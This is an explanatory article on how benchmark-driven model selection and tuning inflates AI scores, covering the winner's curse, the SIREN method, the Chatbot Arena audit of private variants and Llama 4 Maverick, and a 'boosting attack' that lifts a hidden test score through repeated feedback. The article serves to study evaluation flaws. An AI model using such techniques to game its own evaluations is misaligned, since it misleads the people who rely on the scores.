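# Benchmarks as implicit optimisation targets: how selecting and tuning AI models against public tests distorts what the tests measure

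## What a benchmark measures and how it comes to steer development

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. One of the best known, MMLU, consists of 14,042 multiple-choice questions at college level, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Companies quote these scores when they launch a model, and buyers and investors use them to judge what it can do. Long before launch, the same companies also use the scores to decide how to train the model and which version to keep. The benchmark then becomes a target for development, which can make it a less accurate measure of the model's abilities.

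### Items, scores and fresh data

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a problem that fixes what the model must predict, a dataset with separate portions for training and evaluation, a metric, and a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by score. This arrangement became standard after DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, adopted it in the late 1980s. The agency had funded decades of research on machine translation and vision that came with grand promises, and it wanted a way to measure progress.

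The standard textbook method divides the data into three sets. The model learns from the training set. The developer uses the validation set to choose between settings. The developer doesn't look at the test set until the end, then computes the final score on its items, which are questions with known answers.

Nobody cares about those particular items for their own sake. What people want to know is the fresh-data score, the score the model would get on new items drawn in the same way. The test score estimates it by an average:

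$$\text{test score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s\big(f(x_i),y_i\big),\qquad \text{fresh-data score}=\mathbb{E}\big[s(f(X),Y)\big]$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* a question, *y* its correct answer, *n* the number of items, and *s* equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who work with errors instead of scores, require that the items be independent of the model, that they be drawn independently from a single distribution, and that there be enough of them. The last requirement can be quantified. If a model's fresh-data score is 70% and the test has 500 items, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), about two percentage points, so roughly 95% of such tests would give a score between 66% and 74%.

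Independence from the model is harder to keep. The formula assumes that *f* is fixed before anyone draws the items. In the extreme case, a model that stored the test answers and could otherwise only guess would score 100% on the test and about 25% on new four-option questions. In a milder and more common case, a developer tries two versions of a model and keeps the second because it gets three more items right. Some of that gain may be luck with these particular questions, so the score may overstate how well the chosen version would do on new ones. The model now depends on the test set, even though no test item has entered the training data. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that the classical guarantee no longer applies once a team modifies a model because of an earlier score on held-out data.

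Even a perfect estimate of the fresh-data score would not establish what the items measure. Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users take it to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the inference someone draws from a score, not of the test itself. A high score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, supports a claim about how well a model classifies photographs of that kind, but a claim about image classification in general needs further evidence, such as agreement with other image benchmarks.

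### One model from first run to release

A language model is trained in two main phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus, which produces a base model. Post-training uses example answers, and rewards for good answers, to turn the base model into one that follows instructions and solves problems. Fine-tuning is the general term for continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. During training, developers save copies of the model called checkpoints. A candidate is any of the checkpoints, variants or configurations from which a developer chooses.

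Imagine a company that builds a model called Heron. People there read benchmark scores and act on them at seven points.

1. Before the main run, the team trains dozens of tiny models on different mixtures of web text, code and mathematics, and adopts the mixture that scores best.
2. Midway through pretraining, coding scores lag, so engineers add more code.
3. Towards the end of pretraining, the team tests extra datasets in short trial runs and keeps the ones that lift the maths scores.
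4. In post-training, it runs the same recipe at four learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each update moves the model) and keeps the best result.
5. It lets the final, reward-based stage run for as long as scores climb, then picks the best checkpoint.
6. Managers compare the finalist with competitors' published numbers and decide whether to release it or send it back for another month.
7. Whoever writes the launch announcement has forty results to hand and room for twelve.

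Heron is invented, but much of this routine is documented for Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI published with its data, code and intermediate checkpoints. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report that they chose the pretraining mixture by training many 30-million-parameter models, scoring each on a suite of tasks, and fitting a regression to predict scores from mixtures. They then solved for the mixture with the best predicted average score. When they swapped in a suite that emphasised question answering, maths or coding, the procedure returned a mixture that favoured that ability, so the choice of tests shaped the choice of training data. For mathematics, they tried 25 data sources in 80 short trial runs and settled on five. They fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model at four learning rates. After the first release, they continued their best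 reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days and published the result as Olmo 3.1.

Aware of the hazard, the team based its decisions on a large suite of 43 tasks and ran four held-out benchmarks only after the models had been released. Smaller groups take similar precautions. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes using some benchmarks for routine monitoring and reserving others for a single evaluation at the end. In *Agaram 2.5B*, Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) report that their Tamil model chose the expected tool on all 25 prompts of one set, and they disclose that they had used that set to select the checkpoint. For a separate comparison on 100 sealed prompts, they froze the selected checkpoint before generating any replies.

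### The argument, premise by premise

The case for distrusting a released model's score runs as follows.

1. Developers see benchmark scores before they have finished deciding what the model will be.
2. The scores influence which candidates survive and how developers train them further.
3. Part of any score is specific to the benchmark: luck with particular items, say, or practice at one format of question.
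4. So the released model's score is no neutral measurement, because the process that produced the model favoured high values of that same number, including the part that is specific to the benchmark.

The Olmo 3 documentation shows that the first two premises hold for at least one developer. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) builds them into its notation, which treats a score as a function of the model, the benchmark, the evaluation protocol, the allowed resources and the procedure used to select and tune the model. If the notation omits that procedure, two comparisons that look identical may be unequal.

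The third premise is hard to deny in its weak form, since no finite test is perfect. The important question is then how large the distortion is, which the argument does not establish. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for an effect across the field by estimating models' capabilities separately from nine benchmarks that AI developers had optimised for and ten that they had not. If optimisation were inflating scores, developers' models should look stronger on the first group. The comparison found no statistically significant evidence of this, or of strategic reporting. Nineteen benchmarks allow only a coarse comparison, which could easily miss a distortion confined to one or two tests. Still, the result counts against the view that the distortion is large everywhere.

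Benchmark scores influence the model, or the public record, in four ways. *Selection* means keeping the best-scoring of several candidates, as at Heron's fourth step. The winner's score then tends to exceed its score on fresh data, which statisticians call the winner's curse. *Feedback* means consulting the same test repeatedly, so that each new version depends on earlier scores. *Training* means using knowledge of what a benchmark tests to choose data and methods, and it becomes contamination when the test items themselves appear in the training data. *Reporting* means publishing some results and withholding others, a practice familiar from psychology's replication crisis, which changes what outsiders see but not the model.

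### Three kinds of damage

If a model scores 80% on a test but 76% on fresh data, its test score is inflated. This matters to anyone who relies on the absolute score, such as a hospital estimating how many errors to expect.

Inflated benchmark scores can still rank models correctly. If every developer's score is four points too high, the order doesn't change. The ranking is wrong when unequal inflation puts model A above model B even though B would do better on new test items.

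Gains can also be real but narrow. A model may score higher even on new questions of the same kind, while the broader ability that people take the score to measure has improved less or not at all. Writing new questions from the same template cannot expose this, because the problem is the test's construct validity, not the sample of questions.

The Olmo 3 results show how hard it is to identify narrow gains. On the maths suite that guided development, Ettinger and colleagues report 54.7 for their 7-billion-parameter base model and 36.9 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On DeepMind Math, one of the four benchmarks they had held out, the scores are 23.7 and 24.1, so the lead disappears. In coding, Olmo 3 keeps most of its lead, scoring 30.7 against 21.2 on the development suite and 17.1 against 9.1 on the held-out test. These results are consistent with narrow gains in maths and broad gains in coding,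 but they do not establish either. The two maths tests evidently differ a good deal in content, regardless of who tuned for which, since Gaperon 8B ranks last of twelve models on the development suite but second on DeepMind Math.

None of this requires cheating. Engineers are expected to ship the higher-scoring of two versions of a model, and each of Heron's first five steps is ordinary good practice. The statistical effect is the same whatever the motives of the person choosing. Incentives can make the problem worse. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) compare benchmarks to school examinations whose results now influence procurement, investment and governance, and they worry that developers will train for exam skill. Even without such pressure, test-makers and model-makers tend to aim at the same things. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier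 Model Evaluation* traces popular benchmarks from chat and basic knowledge in 2022–23 to agents doing office work now, and at each stage the benchmarks matched what developers were training for.

### Goodhart's law and its limits

People who make this argument usually cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, originally remarked in 1975, when discussing monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The wording most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities.

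Goodhart's law describes a tendency, which has exceptions, without giving a mechanism or a size. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, made the law precise by examining the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal. A benchmark score can be treated as a model's ability plus a discrepancy. Among models above a threshold score, how ability changes as the threshold rises depends on the tails of the two quantities, that is, on how often each takes extreme values. If extreme discrepancies are more common than extreme abilities, top scores come mostly from discrepancy. Optimising the score further is then either useless, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the weak form of the law, or harmful, which they call the strong form.

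If extreme ability is more common than extreme error, a very high score mostly reflects ability, and pursuing higher scores continues to improve it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this benign Goodhart. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal definition in which the correlation between measure and goal falls to zero at the highest scores, but the goal still reaches its maximum.

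These results apply to the limit of extreme optimisation pressure. A developer choosing among a dozen checkpoints, on a test where no score can exceed 100%, is far from that limit. For benchmarks, the law is a reason to check for damage, and each route by which it could occur has to be checked separately.

### Why benchmarks worked anyway

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of the complaints but is more interested in why benchmarks remained useful despite them. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) reduces the method to splitting the data, allowing anything on the training set, ranking models on the test set and letting people compete. Researchers put test sets on the internet, contrary to the statistical doctrine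 that they should be locked away, and popular benchmarks went on to draw millions of downloads and evaluations.

The evidence that benchmarks worked is mostly about rankings. ImageNet guided image recognition through nearly a decade of fierce competition. More than 15,000 papers reported results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and its ranking of popular models largely agrees with ImageNet's. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible except in size. When they trained the main architectures of the period on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet. Accuracies, however, do not carry over even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main contribution of benchmarks to science, and admits that the field escaped the consequences of its habits largely by luck.

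Hardt's own account gives reason to doubt that the luck holds for language models. ImageNet-era competitors trained on the same data, but language models train on huge web crawls that outsiders cannot inspect. One model may have trained on far more material resembling the test than another, and so a weaker model can outrank a stronger one. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, note that current benchmarks give conflicting rankings of models, even where they aim to test similar skills. Quanta Magazine's interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) presents Hardt as believing that the tests are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. One fix he favours is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before comparing them.

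## Choosing the best-scoring of many candidate models

At its fourth step, the company that builds Heron trains the model at four learning rates and keeps the version with the highest score. Even if the four versions are equally good, their scores will differ by a point or two through luck with particular questions, so the winner's score is too high. This is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to buy it.

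Each of the four scores is an unbiased estimate on its own, and no test question has leaked into the training data. The error comes from reporting only the largest score.

### How lucky the winner is

Suppose *N* candidates all have the same fresh-data score μ. Each candidate's test score is μ plus an error, and the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The best score falls below a given value only if all *N* scores do, so the probability of that is the *N*th power of the probability for a single candidate. Averaging over the resulting distribution gives the winner's expected excess:

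$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k(\mu+\varepsilon_k)\Big]-\mu=c_N\,\sigma,\qquad c_N=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}z\,N\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

Here φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. *c*<sub>N</sub> depends only on the number of candidates. The last column below uses a standard error σ of 2.05 points, which corresponds to a 500-item test and a fresh-data score of 70%.

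| Equal candidates | Winner's excess in units of σ | Excess on 500 items at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.8 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.1 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.6 points |

A developer who tries 20 equally good versions of a model and reports the best score will overstate the model's ability by 3.8 points on average. The overstatement grows more slowly as candidates are added. Going from one candidate to ten adds 3.2 points, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 1.5. Two developers who each choose among dozens of candidates therefore inflate their scores by similar amounts, and their relative ranking changes little. A developer who tests a single model and publishes its score is at a disadvantage compared with them.

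In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) checked this effect by simulation. They took up to 50 candidates of equal ability, scored them on 500 items and reported the best score. The average error rose from close to zero with one candidate to 4.3 points with 50, near the 4.6 in the table. About half of the usual 95% confidence intervals around the winner's score lay entirely above the true value, and none lay entirely below it.

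Longer tests reduce the curse, because σ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items. The best of 20 equally good candidates gains only about 0.7 points on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, but about 15 points on a test of 30 questions. Averaging over many benchmarks helps in the same way, which is one advantage of the 43-task suite that guided Olmo 3.

### Why shared luck doesn't count

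The table assumes that one candidate's luck is independent of another's. That is rarely true of checkpoints from the same training run, which all answer the same 500 questions. If the questions happen to be easy, every candidate scores too high by a similar amount, and this shared luck has no influence on which one wins. Only luck that differs between candidates can do that. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation ρ, the winner's expected excess falls to

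$$c_N\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

A developer can work out ρ from how often two candidates disagree, meaning that one is right and the other wrong. If 20 candidates were each 70% accurate and their errors were independent, any two would disagree on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, of the questions. Closely related checkpoints with the same accuracy might disagree on only 10%. The correlation would then be 1 − 10/42, or about 0.76, and the best of the 20 would gain 1.9 points by luck, half the figure for independent candidates.

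Identical copies of a model can get different scores by chance, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Zhang and colleagues had one model answer 1,001 law questions ten times with each of five prompts. For 11.6% of the question-and-prompt pairs, the model was right on some attempts and wrong on others. A developer who runs the same model several times and keeps the best run is therefore also choosing among candidates.

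### When some candidates really are better

Developers try different versions because they expect some to be better. Suppose the candidates' fresh-data scores are themselves normally distributed, with standard deviation τ. Observed scores then vary for two reasons, ability and luck, and their standard deviation is √(τ² + σ²). The winner's expected lead over the average candidate is *c*<sub>N</sub> times that amount. The part of the lead that will survive on new questions is

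$$\mathbb{E}[\text{real lead}\mid\text{observed lead}]=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\times\text{observed lead}$$

This is regression to the mean. With τ = 1 point and the same 500-item test, the fraction is 1/5.2, or about 19%. The best of 20 candidates leads the average by 4.3 points, of which 0.8 are real. The next table shows how these figures change as the candidates become more varied.

| Spread of true scores (τ) | Observed lead of the best of 20 | Real part | Luck |
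|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.8 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 1 point | 4.3 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| 2 points | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 5 points | 10.1 | 8.6 | 1.5 |

Choosing the top scorer is therefore sensible, since in every row but the first, the chosen model is better on average than one picked at random. The mistake is to keep quoting the score used to choose it, because selection inflates that score. The inflation is largest when the candidates are nearly alike, as they usually are late in development, when a team is choosing between neighbouring checkpoints or slightly different learning rates.

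On a longer test, the best-scoring model's lead is smaller and a larger share of it is real. With τ still at 1 point and MMLU's 14,042 questions, the best of 20 models leads the average by 2.0 points, of which 1.7 are real.

The formula also gives a rough correction. A developer can take the variance of the candidates' scores, subtract the variance expected from luck alone, and use the remainder as τ². In the second row, if 20 candidates average 70% and the winner scores 74.3%, the best estimate of the winner's score on fresh data is 70.8%. This correction assumes a normal distribution and requires a decent estimate of τ, which is hard to get from only 20 candidates. A developer can avoid both requirements by scoring the winner again on questions that were not used to choose it.

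### SIREN and the score of a whole search

Developers search over prompts as well as over trained models. A team can take one fixed model, write dozens of instructions for it or have a program write them, try each on benchmark questions and report the best result. Zhang and colleagues examine what the reported number ought to mean after such a search. It could describe the prompt that won. They prefer to evaluate the entire procedure: if a developer ran this search with this budget and then put the result to use, how well would it do on new questions, on average? They write the target as

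$$\theta(B)=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{score of }\hat a(B;D)\text{ on a new item}\big]$$

where *D* is the set of questions used in the search, *B* is the budget, and â(*B*; *D*) is the configuration that the search returns. A second search on other questions might well return a different prompt, and the average covers that possibility.

Their method, SIREN, starts once the search is over and works on a shortlist of the best configurations, which it no longer changes.

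1. Take a pool of questions that the search never used, and split it at random into two halves.
2. Score each shortlisted configuration on the first half, and give higher scorers more weight.
3. Score the configurations again on the second half, and average these scores using the weights.
4. Repeat with new random splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

Within each split, SIREN uses separate questions to choose a configuration and to grade it. It computes confidence intervals by randomly reweighting the questions 2,000 times. The calculation accounts for each question's influence on the weights as well as on the grades, so the intervals include uncertainty from the selection step.

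The main experiments used the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with more answer options. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on both subjects, using two search methods and four budgets, for a total of 176 combinations. They compared SIREN with the common practice of reporting the highest score on the pool. The highest score exceeded their reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN stayed within 0.2 points. They also used each method to judge whether tuning had beaten the default prompt. This judgement was correct in 109 of the 176 cases using the highest score and in 167 using SIREN.

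Most of the gap in these figures, which is up to three points, comes from the real difference between the best configuration and an average one rather than from a winner's curse. SIREN gives a configuration that scores 40% only about 10% more weight than one that scores 30%, so it estimates something close to the average of the shortlist. The reference value follows the same weighting rule.

The mathematics results for one model, Yi-1.5, show the difference. It scored 19.6% with the default prompt. At the second-smallest budget, the best tuned prompt scored 21.4%, while SIREN gave 19.3%, which suggests that tuning had no benefit. But when the experimenters chose the best prompt on one half of the question pool and scored it on the other half, repeating this ten times, the chosen prompts averaged 21.1%, so most of the gain remained on questions that weren't used to choose the prompt.

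Zhang and colleagues recognise the problem and also compare each method with a target that matches its own rule. The highest score is then too high by only 0.22 points on average, and both methods get the direction right in 165 of 176 cases. The 0.22 figure is probably too low, because the comparison treats the observed scores as the truth, so any luck the winner had on those questions counts as ability. The repeated half-and-half test gives a higher estimate, with held-out scores averaging 0.7 to 0.9 points below the highest score on the full pool. This estimate is likely somewhat too high, because half the pool identifies the best prompt less reliably than the whole pool does.

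The winner's curse in these experiments was therefore probably between a fifth of a point and one point. The formula would give about two points for ten equally good, independent candidates with 30% accuracy on the 1,251 mathematics questions. However, some of the shortlisted prompts really were better than others, and much of their luck was shared because they all ran on the same model and answered the same questions.

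SIREN's guarantees hold only for a search that is already complete. Evaluating the full procedure requires repeating the search, which Zhang and colleagues did for one model on the law questions. The value of SIREN's rule after the original search was 0.47 points below the average result of deploying the winner of each new search, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.98 to +1.89. The researchers concluded that the experiment cannot establish that the two values are equivalent.

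### How votes become ratings on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of choosing among many candidates comes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a leaderboard without fixed questions that researchers at several universities launched in 2023. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which models they were. By spring 2025 the site had collected about three million votes, and companies were announcing their models' rankings on it at launch.

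Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 that is also used for ranking players in sport. Each model *i* has a strength β<sub>i</sub>, and the probability that it beats model *j* is

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta_j-\beta_i}}$$

The site finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts them to a familiar scale by multiplying by 400/ln 10 and adding 1,000. On this scale, voters prefer the stronger model about 64% of the time when it leads by 100 points, and about 52% of the time when it leads by 17. If A beats B and B beats C, the method can compare A with C even if no one has voted between them.

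A rating, like a test score, is a noisy estimate. For evenly matched models, the standard error after *n* votes is about 347/√*n* points, which is 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6.3 for 3,000. Many models on the leaderboard are separated by less than this error, so chance can move a model several places.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models in early April 2025, and one of them, Maverick, went straight to second place on Arena's leaderboard. The press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* describes the confusion among users who tried Maverick and thought it worse than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a different version on the leaderboard, one "optimized for conversationality", which it never released. The released version did much worse when Arena's voters compared it with other models.

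Arena said Meta should have been more transparent. The software developer Simon Willison called the site's statement a "pseudo-apology". The episode drew attention to Arena's practice of letting companies put unreleased models on the site under code names and earn a rating before launch. The practice was popular with visitors, who enjoyed trying models early.

Maverick fell because the published score belonged to one candidate and the public received another. The winner's curse cannot explain the fall, since voters probably did prefer the conversational version and more votes would have confirmed it. Even a precise rating of that version would have been wrong for the model people could download.

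### The audit of private testing

At the end of that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper that later appeared at the NeurIPS conference, audited the site using data on two million votes, 243 models and 42 providers (the companies and laboratories that submit models). Some of the auditors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They had a stake in the result, and also access to data that outsiders lack, including the requests that Arena's visitors had sent to Cohere's models.

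Arena removed private tests from the data it published, so the auditors had to find the hidden models themselves. Between January and March 2025, they used a script to start 5,864 comparisons on the site, about 150 a day. The script asked each model for its name and its developer. Arena discards votes cast after a model has revealed its identity, so the script did not affect the ratings.

The auditors attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. All 27 of Meta's appeared before the launch of Llama 4, and Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that can read images. The auditors found none from academic laboratories. Another 14 hidden models gave no usable answer when asked who made them. Such answers can be wrong, so the exact counts are uncertain, though many of Meta's variants gave the same answer dozens of times.

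Earlier changes at the top of the leaderboard hinted at the same practice. A Google Gemini model took first place on November 14, 2024. OpenAI took the lead on November 20, and Google regained it a day later with another Gemini model. The auditors doubt that a company could develop a new leading model within a week, and infer that Google was testing several at once. This evidence is circumstantial but consistent with what they later counted.

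Cohere then tried private testing itself. In March 2025 it submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small model that can read images, without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Cohere also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B that had both looked strong in internal tests. These received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

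Each rating had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the 17-point gap between identical copies is about what chance should produce. The 38-point gap in the second pair is more than twice its standard error, which would rarely happen by chance alone, so at least part of it was probably a real difference in what voters liked. Choosing the higher-scoring model therefore selected for luck in the first pair and mostly for quality in the second, though two pairs of models are a small experiment.

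### How much 27 variants could gain

If Meta's 27 variants had been equally good and each had received 3,000 votes, the best score would have been about 13 points too high, since the constant *c*<sub>27</sub> is 2.0. Those 13 points would turn an even contest into only a 52–48 one, but they would move a model up several places where scores are close together. If Google had chosen among ten equal variants on the same terms, it would have gained about 10 points, leaving Meta only 3 ahead, while a small company with one variant would have gained nothing.

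The total gain is larger when variants differ, as real ones do. The auditors simulated this case, and the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points above the starting level. A summary box in one version of the audit gives a gain of 100 points from ten variants, but the main text and the appendix both support the lower figure. Under the appendix's formula, a gain of 100 points from ten variants would require true ratings to vary more than twice as much as they do in its worked example.

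The auditors misleadingly describe the whole gain as bias. In the appendix's example, the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant receives 3,000 votes. By the formula for real differences, 400/440, or 91%, of the winner's lead is real. The gain would remain even with unlimited votes, as the auditors point out, but the winner would then be the variant that voters like best, and its rating would be correct.

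Testing several variants can still make the leaderboard a poor guide to which company is better at building models. In another of the simulations, a company whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger rival because it could test several variants and the rival submitted only one. The leaderboard correctly ranked the two submitted models by voter preference, but the rival might have had an even better variant that it never got to test.

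### What else private testing brings

A company that tests on Arena also receives the prompts that visitors type. When Cohere went from testing one variant to testing three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. The auditors estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

These requests are useful because visitors repeat them. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure how much the data could help, the auditors fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model with the same amount of training, but with Arena examples making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the data. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena's visitors, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge.

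| Training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU did not improve. The auditors conclude that the gain is specific to Arena. MMLU is a weak check on that because its questions are multiple-choice, and a model could become much better at answering open requests without learning more about MMLU's subjects, such as college chemistry. Tests on open requests from people who don't use Arena would have been more informative. Another limitation is that a model judged the answers, although ArenaHard results usually agree closely with Arena's human votes. The experiment does show that a modest amount of Arena data can greatly improve a model's performance on Arena's kind of task. Using the data this way is training on the test task, which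 is easier for a company with many private variants on Arena.

The audit's other main complaint is about models that leave the comparison. Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but the auditors found 205 that had almost stopped receiving votes. The share of requests in English fell from more than 80% in 2023 to nearly 50% by early 2025, so a model that has left keeps a rating earned on an older mix of requests. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through changed the ranking of the other three.

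### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* thanked the auditors and said the site would make improvements after its discussions with them, but disputed several findings.

Arena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so their ratings are no evidence of a difference in quality, and that it saw no evidence that their rankings would differ. The first point is right, and it is also what the winner's curse predicts. If two copies of one model can differ by 17 points through chance, a company that publishes the higher rating benefits from chance. Arena's second point is stronger than the four models between the copies might suggest, because its official rank accounts for margins of error, so models with overlapping intervals can share a place. But a reader who sorts the table by rating will still see one copy five lines above the other.

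Arena's more important argument is that private results never appear on the leaderboard. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the team stressed it ranks only the final model a company releases. This does not answer the objection by itself, because the winner's curse arises when someone looks at many scores and publishes only the best, which Arena's rule allows.

New votes would answer it. If Arena calculates the released model's rating only from votes cast after the company has made its choice, the luck of the private phase drops out and the expected inflation is zero. If it keeps the private votes, the inflation shrinks as others arrive. With *n*<sub>0</sub> private votes and *n*<sub>1</sub> later ones, what remains is

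$$c_N\,\sigma\times\frac{n_0}{n_0+n_1}$$

where σ is the standard error after the private votes. For the best of 27 equal variants with 3,000 private votes, the inflation starts at about 13 points. It falls to about 6 after another 3,000 votes and to little more than 1 after another 27,000. So the rating is least reliable in the first days after a launch, when it gets the most attention.

Fresh votes don't remove the real part of the advantage, and Arena doesn't think they should. Its team told critics that if early testing helps companies satisfy millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is reasonable if Arena's voters resemble the people who will use the model and their votes reflect what those people need. Maverick gives reason to doubt the second condition, because the version that won votes was tuned for pleasant conversation.

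The two sides also disagree about who could test private variants. Arena says that any provider may submit as many as it likes, within the site's capacity, and that large laboratories naturally submit more. The auditors infer from the pattern of use that only some providers knew about the option. Cohere itself had never submitted a private variant before the experiment. This pattern could reflect favouritism, but it could also arise if the option was open to everyone and smaller teams had not noticed it or had no spare models to submit. The explanation makes little difference to the ratings, because a provider that tests one model is at the same disadvantage either way.

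The auditors asked Arena to stop companies from withdrawing scores, to show the results of every variant, and to set a public limit on how many each provider may test. As of July 2026, Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets conditions for rating unreleased models. The company must give Arena access to the model for at least 30 days, or Arena will remove the model from the leaderboard. The company must also promise publicly that everyone will be able to use the model within two weeks of the score's release.

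These conditions would have ruled out the Maverick entry, because Meta never released that version. They do not remove the winner's curse, since a company can meet both with the luckiest of 27 variants. For already public models, Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes before it lists a rating. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is still 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants, if chosen using those same votes, would be rated 22 points too high.

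## Repeated feedback from the same test: what theory predicts

The formulas for the winner's curse assume that every candidate exists before anyone sees a score, but Heron's engineers use scores to decide what to build next. When they notice that coding scores lag, they change the training data, score the new version and change the data again. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, and they call the resulting gap between the test score and the score on fresh data adaptive overfitting. In the worst case, this gap is far larger than the one caused by the winner's curse, and a developer can create it without seeing any test questions.

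### When the models are fixed in advance

Suppose a developer has finished *k* models before anyone draws the *n* test items. For any one of these models, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the risk of a misleading score. The probability that the test score differs from the fresh-data score by more than ε is at most 2e<sup>−2ε²n</sup>. The union bound extends this to all the models. It holds that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the combination of the two:

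$$P\big(\text{any of the }k\text{ scores is off by more than }\varepsilon\big)\le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Let δ be the risk of failure that the developer will accept. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 items, 500 models and δ = 0.05, ε is about 2.2 points. The developer can be 95% confident that all 500 test scores, including the winner's, are within 2.2 points of what the models would score on fresh data. This margin grows slowly as models are added, because it depends on the logarithm of their number. It is 1.4 points for one model and 3.0 for a million.

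This reasoning fails once later models depend on earlier scores. The bound adds up 500 small probabilities, each for a model that would have been the same whichever questions were in the test. If the engineers build version two in response to version one's score, different questions might have led them to build a different version two. A safe bound has to cover every model they might have built after any scores they might have seen, and the number of such models can be enormous even if the engineers build only a handful.

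### Scoring 57% by flipping coins

Blum and Hardt show how much damage repeated feedback can do with what they call the boosting attack. Suppose a hidden test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The organiser returns the percentage of correct answers on each submitted sheet, but never discloses which answers were right. A slightly strengthened version of the attack works as follows.

1. Fill in 500 answer sheets by flipping a coin for every question, and submit them all.
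2. Reverse every answer on each sheet that scored below 50%.
3. For each question, take the answer that most of the 500 sheets now give, and submit the result.

The random scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of half a point. After the reversals, every sheet is at or above 50%, and the average is 50.4%. On any given question, each sheet is right with probability 0.504. Among 500 sheets, the expected number of correct votes is 252, with a standard deviation of about 11, so the majority is right 57% of the time. On fresh questions, the sheets' answers are still random, so the vote scores 50%.

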